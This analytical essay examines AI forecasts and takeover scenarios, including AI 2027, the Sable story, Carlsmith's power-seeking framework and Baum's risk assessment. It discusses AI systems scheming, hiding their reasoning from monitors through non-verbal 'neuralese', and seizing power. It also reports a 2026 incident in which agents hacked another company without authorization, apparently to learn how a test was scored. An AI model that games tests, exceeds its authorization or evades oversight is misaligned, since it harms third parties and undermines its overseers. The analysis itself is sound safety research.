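The best-known recent forecast of this kind, Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), did much better. It began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened as described. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

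Kokotajlo finished his story more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In it, companies train larger models on images as well as text and then adjust them to answer questions and chat. By 2023 the hype is "insane". In 2024 companies stop building much larger models and concentrate on refining the ones they have. In 2025 progress comes from letting models run for longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious work.

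In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer, who also used AI models to repeat part of Arb's scoring, graded 35 of the predictions himself. His marks for each year in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) add up as follows:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

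Spicer was most impressed by Kokotajlo's predictions that revenue would repay the cost of training within about a year, and that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The worst predictions were that growth in chatbot users would slow in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Spicer thought the technical predictions were generally better than the social ones, as Wise and Arb had found with much older forecasts. He also thought Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what the models could do.

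A hit rate of 54% is good for predictions this detailed, but the rate fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. Spicer spent about an hour on the marking and relied mostly on intuition. He reports an average mark of 1.43 out of 2, although his yearly figures give 1.34. Asimov's average in Arb's report was 0.82, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so a higher average over three years is not very impressive.

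Kokotajlo assumed the same design but still made mistakes about how engineers would develop it. He expected models to learn to act by playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and then a wide range of video games. An AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he had forecast, but he later admitted that it did so in a less general way than he had expected. Companies instead made much of their progress by training models on mathematics and programming problems. He also wrote that in 2024 a model's written notes to itself would tend to drift into gibberish, but that year OpenAI released a model that reasoned usefully in such notes. He later said the main thing he would change was the emphasis on video games.

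The story also stops just before its most important event, an AI takeover that Kokotajlo had included in a partial draft of 2027. He later explained that he wanted this on the record because many readers had found the earlier years plausible without noticing where they led. Spicer's marks are evidence that Kokotajlo understood where chatbots were heading, but they don't cover the takeover.

### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

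In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superhuman AI within three years. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland estimated, for each measurable prediction, how fast real progress had been compared with the scenario. A score of 1 meant progress was on schedule, and 0.5 meant it was half as fast. Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 0.65. At that speed, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen and a half months.

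The average covers very different results:

- **Programming test.** The best score on a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Company value.** A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
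- **The lead.** The scenario put the top company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the gap between the leading American companies was two months at most.

The overall figure also depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged the results within each category first. A plain average over all 15 would have been 75%. One important forecast was the length of programming task that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The graders had two versions of it because the graph they originally published contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

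In an update that summer, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and used 75% for its calculations. Some of the rise may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the programming test. The project calculated that at the 75% pace, companies would have an "automated coder" in mid-2027. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The project also acknowledged some clear misses, including that the Chinese government had not merged its country's AI projects as the scenario described and that a survey showed no increase in how much the public thought about AI.

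Critics dispute the measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares *AI 2027* with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the real research tasks AI can handle are far shorter than the scenario projected, and that the gap is widening. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and much real work is messier. But Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again. He thinks many of the forecasters now changing their minds should have done so months ago.

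### Right about the design, wrong about the speed

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but most forecasters have recently predicted too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He estimated that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

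The Forecasting Research Institute has found a similar bias. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median forecast from its expert panel substantially underestimated progress.

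Forecasters sometimes err in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated benchmark scores for that year. In the survey it discusses, for instance, they expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the best score was 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

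A forecaster can assume the right design and still get the speed badly wrong because of one number. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast advanced AI by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a very capable neural network, and when someone could afford it. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware costs, but had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243. Cotra had based her rate mainly on progress on one image-recognition task, and had said she trusted this part of her forecast least.

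### Five years and several decades

Kokotajlo's success and Simon's failure suggest that assuming the present design will continue works better over about five years than over several decades. Companies order chips, build data centres and hire staff for the design they already use, so a new one needs time to overtake it. The transformer appeared in 2017, and transformer language models led the field by the early 2020s. In 2021, Kokotajlo could therefore already see the design that would matter in 2026, which nobody could have described in 1965.

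Forecasts of what advanced AI will be built from can become outdated within five years. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players after practising against itself. At the time, many researchers saw learning by trial and error in games as the main route to general AI. That December, OpenAI released software for training programs on thousands of games and websites. By 2021 language models had overtaken that approach, although researchers later returned to trial and error as a way to train them. A correct forecast can also look wrong for decades, as a bet on neural networks made in 1958 would have for much of the next half century.

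The record of successful short-term forecasts is also small. *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027* share an author and cover a boom in the same technology, so they are closer to one case than two. People graded *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, because it had turned out well. He wrote it for a workshop that invited others to write their own stories, and a fair test would grade all of them. His may have been less unusual than it looks, since others who followed language models closely in 2021 could have expected much the same.

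Most of the graders had a stake in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own scenario. Alexander was promoting a new scenario that he and Kokotajlo had written together when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in 2021. He then listed several things Kokotajlo got wrong. Spicer was more independent, but he changed several marks after showing them to Lifland. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their estimates and some embarrassing misses, so an outsider could mark the same predictions again.

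## Which parts of a takeover scenario depend on the language-model design

An account of an AI takeover may describe in detail how the AI works, and some of those details may matter as little as the microfilm in the memex. To find out which ones matter, a reader can list the claims that must all be true for the AI to end up in control, then check whether each would still hold for an AI of another design.

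Six such premises appear in most takeover scenarios:

1. The AI is capable enough to gain control.
2. It makes plans and acts on them.
3. Some of its goals conflict with what people want.
4. It understands its situation, including that it is an AI and that people can switch it off.
5. It gets an opportunity.
6. Nobody stops it in time.

By 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, writers on AI safety had published at least seven well-known AI takeover scenarios. These differ mainly in how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take control, and the systems' goals. In the most familiar one, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single system quickly surpasses human intelligence in a world much like today's. Paul Christiano described a slower one in 2019, in which governments and companies train many systems to improve figures such as reported crime or life satisfaction. The systems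 improve the figures without giving people what they wanted, and people gradually lose control. Andrew Critch imagined an automated economy that maximises production and eventually uses up resources people need to live.

None of these seven scenarios requires a language model. In one of Critch's, the systems have an advanced command of language, but systems of another design could have that ability too. Most of the scenarios do assume that engineers train the systems to score well on some measure. This much broader assumption covers programs that learn from video games as well as those that learn from text, but not hand-written programs like Herbert Simon's in the 1960s.

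### When an AI would have reason to seek power

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over. It would need to search for plans, consider some that involve gaining power, act on the plan it chose, and stick to it. It would also need to care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. For example, someone who has to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. The AI's incentives would also have to favour the attempt overall.

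Carlsmith later illustrated these incentives with an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms (her ambition, *A*), how much she minds lying and stealing (her inhibition, *I*), how much she would hate to fail (*F*), and how content she is with her job (*S*). If *p* is her chance of success, a simple version of the framework has her steal only when:

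*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 30, *F* is 80 and *S* is 20. At a 50% chance of success, stealing is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 80 = −5, which is less than *S*, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were better than two in three. At 99%, stealing is worth 68.5, far more than keeping her job.

The classic arguments for AI takeover assume that an AI would have something like a 99% chance of success and many ways to take over. It would then have little reason to worry about failing and could probably find a way that it doesn't mind, so even a slight preference for being in control would be enough. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. He finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows how little effort Bostrom expected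 a takeover to require. It is much less clear that an AI would try if it had a real chance of failing or only a few possible routes.

No term in the formula refers to text, neural networks or training. But an AI's design can change the value of each term and determine whether the AI plans at all.

### The premises under another design

| Premise | What language models contribute | Under another design |
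|---|---|---|
| Capable enough | Broad knowledge learned from text; ever larger training runs | Survives if the design reaches the same ability, but dates based on today's trends may not |
| Plans and acts | Long reasoning in words; practice on tasks with many steps | Survives, because customers want systems that can do long tasks |
| Conflicting goals | A character learned from human writing, then altered by rewards | The general worry survives for systems trained on imperfect rewards, but the particular goals do not |
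| Understands its situation | Text about AI, companies and people | Mostly survives, though the knowledge may come later or from elsewhere |
| Gets an opportunity | Gradual public release; many copies with access to computers | Survives wherever people give AI important work |
| Not stopped in time | Readable reasoning, costly training runs and gradual release help people to stop it | Depends most on design, and a change could make stopping it easier or harder |

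Human brains show that a physical system can have general intelligence, so language models need not be the only way to get it. But the existence of human-level intelligence doesn't show that a machine could become intelligent enough to overpower humanity, just as the condor's flight didn't show that a heavier machine could fly. The ability a takeover would require also varies between scenarios. Bostrom's single system has to outmatch everyone else, while Christiano's many systems need only be good enough for people to depend on them.

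A language model can write a good plan without acting on it. Carlsmith makes this distinction, and it means that a model's clever answers don't prove it has plans of its own. The distinction matters less for systems that companies train to finish a week's programming or run a business. Companies want AI that can do such work whatever its design, so the premise that AI will act on plans doesn't depend on language models. It is harder to say how far ahead such systems would look. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments, because many useful tasks take a short time and few customers need an AI that cares about the distant future.

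**Conflicting goals.** Part of this premise applies to any AI that learns from rewards. Engineers reward what they can check, which may differ from what they want. A factory manager who judges staff only by output has the same problem. The premise also includes very specific guesses about which goals an AI would pick up, and those depend on its training. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rewards them for anything. A system that had learned only from trial and error might have no such concepts, which could make its goals stranger. Engineers might instead write a system's goals into it directly. They would then at least know what the goals were, even if they had chosen badly.

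Some writers argue that most of the goals an AI could have would lead it to seek power. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with a good reply, which is that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but carmakers don't arrange the parts at random. We don't yet know, for any AI design, whether developers can choose goals as reliably as carmakers choose arrangements. Conflicting goals also don't have to lead to conflict. People with different values mostly trade and compromise, since fighting does damage and may fail, though that is less reassuring if one side is far stronger.

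**Understanding its situation.** Language models are trained on text about language models, the companies that make them and the tests those companies run. An AI that learned from games or scientific data wouldn't get this knowledge so early. It would still need much of this knowledge to run a company or manage a research project, so a takeover scenario can still assume that the more useful systems understand their situation. A specialised AI that predicts weather or designs chips might never need it.

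**Opportunity.** Opportunity depends largely on what people let AI systems do. Carlsmith divides ways of preventing trouble into motivation control (shaping what an AI wants) and option control (limiting what it can do). Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by putting locks on doors. Motivation control depends heavily on how the AI learns, but many forms of option control don't. For example, a rule that two people must approve a large payment works in much the same way whatever kind of AI requests it.

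A new design could remove any of three advantages people have in stopping a takeover by language models. Language models reason partly in words, which people or other programs can read for signs of trouble. Training a leading model takes so many chips that governments can tell roughly who is able to do it. Companies have also usually released gradually better models, so the public has seen the faults of one before meeting the next.

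Writers who expect a new design disagree about how much warning it would give. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects it to need so little computing power that governments would struggle to control it. A commenter replies that it would probably work first on very large clusters of computers. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, AI companies already have enough computing power to scale up a promising new design quickly. If so, even a design that first appeared in an expensive data centre might leave people little time to react.

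A change of design could also make AI easier to control. Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful work from systems that don't meet some of his conditions, such as ones that care only about the next few minutes or don't plan coherently. If systems like these turned out cheaper or better than today's agents, some takeover scenarios would become less likely.

### How *AI 2027* changes the design

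*AI 2027* only partly fits the common criticism that takeover scenarios assume a bigger version of today's chatbot. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin with language models and then change them several times. In January 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training and gets an update every day. In March, automated researchers help produce Agent-3, which has a new kind of memory and no longer has to reason in words.

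The second change lets a language model pass intermediate results back to itself as lists of numbers instead of text. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it needs more steps of reasoning than it can fit into producing one token, it has to write down its intermediate results and read them back. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Inside the model, information travels as lists of several thousand numbers, and feeding those lists back into the model could carry over 1,000 times as much information per step. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese", because people would find the lists very hard to read. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of lists of numbers instead of written notes.

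Researchers at Meta had published a version of neuralese in 2024, but as far as Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew, no leading company used it in its best models. They thought this was because it made training less efficient. A language model learning from an existing sentence can practise predicting every word at once because all the words are already there, but with neuralese each step has to wait for the result of the one before. They expected better techniques to make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027.

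Kokotajlo and colleagues also described what would happen if they were wrong. AIs might learn to reason in artificial languages that people couldn't follow, or companies might train the written reasoning to look so respectable that it was no longer a reliable guide to the AIs' thinking. Either would have much the same effect on their story. But they thought that if AIs were still reasoning mostly honestly in English when the AIs automated AI research, people would notice conflicting goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

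Readable reasoning also matters in the scenario's alternative ending. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes how OpenBrain deploys an AI that it does not trust but can supervise because the AI thinks in English. The company can therefore use the AI's research while people read the results and argue about them. In Kokotajlo and his colleagues' scenario, the outcome depends partly on a choice between two versions of the same general design.

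AI 2027 relies even more on the language-model design in its account of the AI's goals. In this account, a model first learns to imitate many kinds of author, then settles into the character of a helpful and honest assistant, and practice at difficult tasks gradually distorts that character. By September, Agent-4 mainly wants to continue AI research and increase its knowledge and influence, with almost no concern for what people want. AI 2027 presents this account as a best guess and notes that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have. An AI that never learned to imitate authors could not go wrong in this way, although its developers might still reward the wrong things.

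Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs in the scenario, is further from today's models. AI 2027 introduces it as "arguably a completely new paradigm", though one that still involves neural networks. The scenario describes Agent-5's role but doesn't try to work out its mechanism, which is about as much as anyone could predict if Popper and MacIntyre are right.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, can learn and remember much as a person does. It also gets better when it runs on more machines at once, because its copies share what they learn. Like Agent-3, it reasons mostly in lists of numbers, each 16,384 numbers long. Each of its 200,000 chips produces a hundred lists a second, for a total of more than a trillion in sixteen hours. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that if each list were worth only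 one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much.

Sable's new way of thinking affects the premise about stopping it. Its makers have tested their safeguards on earlier models, but one safeguard fails because it depended on the old way of thinking. Sable's ability to cause harm did not depend on thinking that way.

*If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents a video version of the story by AI in Context, which is part of the organisation. The video restores much of today's design. Its Sable reasons in tokens and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that AI in Context made some changes for simplicity and others to stay closer to current AI. AI in Context wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major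 breakthrough in design.

The two versions show that writers can tell nearly the same story with either design. This is weak evidence that the events could happen with either, because a writer can simply assume that an AI is capable enough, whether it is a language model or a machine with a new kind of memory.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know the design. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they write that they meant to warn people about superintelligence and not about language models in particular. Another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, gives three other ways their story could have begun:

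- a breakthrough in memory or in learning produces a much more general kind of AI
- language models stop improving, the excitement fades, and researchers find a better method years later
- no breakthrough happens, and people slowly hand over more of the economy to AI until they can no longer take it back

They set the story near the present because that was easier to write. In their view, the real future would contain so many strange details that an accurate story would seem less believable, much as an account of social media would have baffled most people in 1925. They call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". This reasonably answers readers who object to a single detail, but the case then rests on their claim that almost every path leads to the same ending, which they have to support with general arguments instead of the story. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises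 those arguments as vague and complains that the book relies on parables where it needs evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also defend their choice of one leading AI in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, which notes that AlphaGo and ChatGPT each had almost no equals when they were released. The two programs had different designs, which suggests that an early lead doesn't depend on the language-model design. But rivals soon caught up with ChatGPT, and a short lead would matter only if an AI could use it very quickly.

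Even where the two scenarios depart from the technology of their time, they draw on research from that time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues took non-verbal reasoning from a 2024 paper, and Yudkowsky and Soares refer to discoveries made late that year. These additions are more like improvements to an existing device than radically new technologies, which fits Ward's finding that people invent new things by altering familiar ones. The additions could still be right, especially over a few years, but their appearance in both scenarios is weak evidence for them, because both groups were following the same research.

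### Baum's analysis of language models

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked a narrower question than the scenario writers. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared what an AI might need for a takeover with what language models could do. He took six abilities from Bostrom's work and added dangerous goals:

- improving its own intelligence
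- making strategies
- manipulating people
- hacking
- developing technology
- doing economically valuable work

Baum expressed the risk, *R*, as *P*ₜ × *P*ₖ. *P*ₜ is the probability that the AI could take over, which depends on the six abilities, and *P*ₖ is the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results if it could. Since *P*ₖ is at most 1, the risk is at most *P*ₜ, so Baum focused mostly on the abilities. He gave no numbers because he thought the uncertainty was too great.

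Baum found some sign of all six abilities but large gaps in most of them. Strategy was the weakest. For example, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". It gave "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Language models could help people with hacking and research, but Baum saw little evidence that they could carry out such projects on their own. He concluded that the models of the time had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He didn't put it at zero because researchers might have missed some abilities or be wrong about which ones a takeover needs, and the models might have hidden what they could do.

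Baum was less sure about later models. He suspected that deep learning, the use of large neural networks to find patterns in data, had fundamental limits, but he knew that other experts disagreed and that language models had already surprised people. He also considered systems that combine a language model with other programs, such as the AI that learned to play Diplomacy. If the language model handled conversation and another program handled strategy, the whole system would no longer be bound by the limits of language models.

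One of Baum's takeover scenarios depends heavily on the language-model design. In it, a language model takes over the world to get more resources for choosing the best next token. This requires the AI's goal to be what its training measured. Evolution favoured ancestors who had more descendants, but people don't generally want to have as many as possible. Similarly, an AI trained to predict tokens might not have prediction as its goal. Baum offered the scenario only as an illustration and acknowledged that some researchers would deny that language models have goals at all.

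Several of his observations are now out of date. He described models that reasoned poorly over many steps, but later models review and extend long chains of reasoning. He also doubted that language models had a sound business behind them. OpenAI's revenue has since grown quickly, although that doesn't show the company is profitable. In his later essay, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions on planning and motivation.

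Using Baum's findings about GPT-4 to dismiss the risk from 2026 models would be an example of assumption drag. Baum recommended watching for improvement in the abilities on his list, and his method still works for newer models and other designs. The method's main limitation is that the list has no separate entry for people's efforts to stop an AI, which is the premise that depends most on the AI's design.

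### Evidence from 2026

Baum thought there was still a large gap between language models helping people to hack and hacking on their own. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation of agents that had hacked on their own. During a cybersecurity test in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, without authorization. METR thought the agents had probably been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

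The incident is good evidence that AI systems of the present design can pursue a goal together in ways their developers don't want. It is much weaker evidence that they want power, because finding out how a test works is a narrow aim. It also doesn't show that they could have kept control of anything once people responded. It matters to the question of design mainly because it shows that some premises of a takeover scenario no longer require a new kind of AI.

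In September, OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. The statement doesn't show that monitoring had become impossible or that Astra had goals of its own. People can read a model's reasoning only because language models reason in words, so this safeguard depends on the design. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected it to fail when models stopped thinking in words, but OpenAI's statement suggests that it can weaken while they still do.

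## How uncertainty about design affects a scenario's credibility

In *AI 2027*, an AI stops having to reason in words in March 2027. A reader who finds this unlikely has a good reason to doubt the story, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will ever take over, because the probability of a takeover also includes takeovers that happen in other ways.

### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that one of them happens:

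P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*B*)

Under the conjunction rule, adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described asking 142 students about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. The students had to say whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

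The researchers found a similar pattern among professionals. In 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%.

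The forecasters' answers are easier to defend than the students'. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to the crisis that the other group had not considered, in which case the other group's estimate was too low. Someone who becomes more worried after reading a takeover scenario may likewise have learned something, or may just have been swayed by a vivid story.

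Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they warned that the results don't show how common it is. They also found ways to reduce it. In one problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second. When the researchers asked about 100 men instead of percentages, and had students first estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 11% made the mistake. A reader could apply this method to a takeover scenario by imagining 100 possible futures and counting how many contain each event.

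Stories can also make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people who judge by scenarios overestimate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, relative to an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. When a careful plan fails, for example, it usually fails in a way that had seemed unlikely. If AI could take over by many routes, a reader who dismissed each one as far-fetched could badly underestimate the total risk. Plans for keeping AI under control are also chains of likely steps, so they can look safer than they are.

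A takeover is at least as likely as any single story that ends in one. Showing that one such story is very unlikely therefore puts no upper limit on the chance of a takeover.

### Adding up the designs

To estimate the total chance of a takeover, a forecaster has to include the routes that no story describes. One way is to divide the possible futures by the design of the AI:

P(takeover) = P(LLM design) × P(takeover given LLM design) + P(other design) × P(takeover given other design)

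The figures below are illustrative. Suppose there is a 65% chance that the first AI capable of a takeover is a language model, and a 10% chance that such a model would take over. Together these contribute 0.65 × 0.10, or 6.5%. That leaves a 35% chance of another design, which might be safer or more dangerous:

| Chance of takeover given another design | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.065 + 0.35 × 0.05 | About 8% |
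| 20% | 0.065 + 0.35 × 0.20 | 13.5% |

A forecaster who assumed the system would be a language model would have put the risk at 10%. If she is wrong about the design, the true risk could be lower or higher. Allowing for other designs changes her estimate by the probability of another design multiplied by the difference between the two risks, so the estimate stays the same if the designs are equally dangerous. Even if she were certain that every other design was harmless, it would fall only to 6.5%.

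The formula requires every future AI to count as one design or the other, but a language model with a new kind of memory, like the one in *AI 2027*, could count as either. It also needs probabilities that can't be estimated from a record of past takeovers, so the total is only as reliable as the guesses used instead. The calculation can still show which disagreements matter.

### Whether another design will replace language models

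In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that researchers will eventually find a different, much more efficient learning method similar to the human brain's. He points to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that such a method exists. Nobody yet understands how the cortex learns, but he thinks its method is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome.

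Byrnes expects little warning because of how such an AI would learn. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing. A system that had to work everything out for itself would seem unimpressive until it was close to human ability, and could then pass it quickly. He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It took a lot of work to make such a program as good as a skilled person, but little more to make it far better. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, spread over at most about two years.

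Byrnes also expects this design to be more dangerous. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that, without some conceptual breakthrough, it would scheme against people and not care whether they lived or died. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 90%. Someone who kept the illustrative 65% and 10% but accepted 90% for other designs would get a total of 38%. In June 2026 Byrnes said he regretted writing that language models would "plateau". He explained that they might keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, but never acquire other abilities that matter more.

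The best-known reply came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) examines how much AI would gain from further scaling once it matched the best humans. In his comment under Byrnes's post, Greenblatt put the chance that "LLMs basically scaled to AGI (or really full automation of AI R&D)" at "maybe like 65%", assuming AGI arrives before 2035. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can. His estimate included language models that companies had trained further by rewarding them for completing tasks.

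Greenblatt was much less confident that scaled-up language models would themselves be the first superintelligence. He guessed 30% and said he felt even more confused about that question. The difference matters because the AI that takes over might be a successor that language models helped to invent. Using 30% instead of 65% in the formula changes one illustrative total from about 8% to 6.5% and the other from about 13.5% to 17%.

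Greenblatt also doubted that a new design would arrive so suddenly. He gave a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He thought that people usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one, and that a new kind of AI would probably work first on a great deal of computing power. He also saw the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, but with a strength of only about two to one, which would lower someone's confidence in a sudden arrival from 90% to about 82%.

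Past forecasts support Greenblatt's view on suddenness, though not decisively. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have been developed many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The brain is good evidence that a machine could learn more efficiently than a language model, but knowing that something is possible has not helped people much in predicting when or how it would be achieved. Byrnes estimates the computing power, research time and character of a learning method that nobody has discovered. Popper's argument implies that he can describe what the method would do but has little basis for such specific claims about how it would work.

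Many researchers agree with Byrnes that today's approach is not enough. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This does not necessarily contradict Greenblatt's 65%, because the questions differ. Someone might give language models a 24% chance of reaching AGI before 2035 and any other design a 13% chance. She would think language models will probably not reach AGI by then, but if AGI does arrive before 2035, the chance that it came from a language model is 24 out of 37, or 65%. Some respondents may also have taken "scaling up current AI approaches" to exclude new training methods, and companies have changed their methods since the survey.

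Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was still arguing in September 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. The essay then estimates how long a replacement might take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. In its usual mathematical form, something that has lasted *a* years has this chance of lasting at least *t* more:

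*a*/(*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. This rule therefore gives a 50% chance that something equally important will arrive within nine years, and a 25% chance that it will arrive within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance of arrival within about five years.

The essay's own list of landmarks provides one test of the rule. The list puts multi-layer neural networks in 1967 and the next landmark, modern deep learning, in 2010. A forecaster using the rule in 1977 would have expected to wait about ten more years, but would have waited 33. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 23% chance, so this one case doesn't refute it. A bigger problem is that the next major design might not lead to AGI either, so a 25% chance of a new design within a few years is not a 25% chance of AGI.

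### Arguing from the limits of today's models

A sceptic who is certain that AGI will need a design other than language models removes only the first half of the formula. The second half then gets all the weight, and the illustrative total becomes either 5% or 20%. Some sceptics argue that language models cannot do something a takeover would require, such as learning continually from experience, and conclude that AI will not take over. They may be right about language models, but to show that the risk is low, they also have to argue that the other design would be safe or that nobody will build it.

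Bickerton's proof that no rocket could reach the Moon failed because he had considered only one fuel. Newcomb's doubts about aeroplanes were mistaken because existing engines and materials turned out to be enough. A sceptic about AI could be wrong in either way, since engineers might find another design or get around the limits of the present one.

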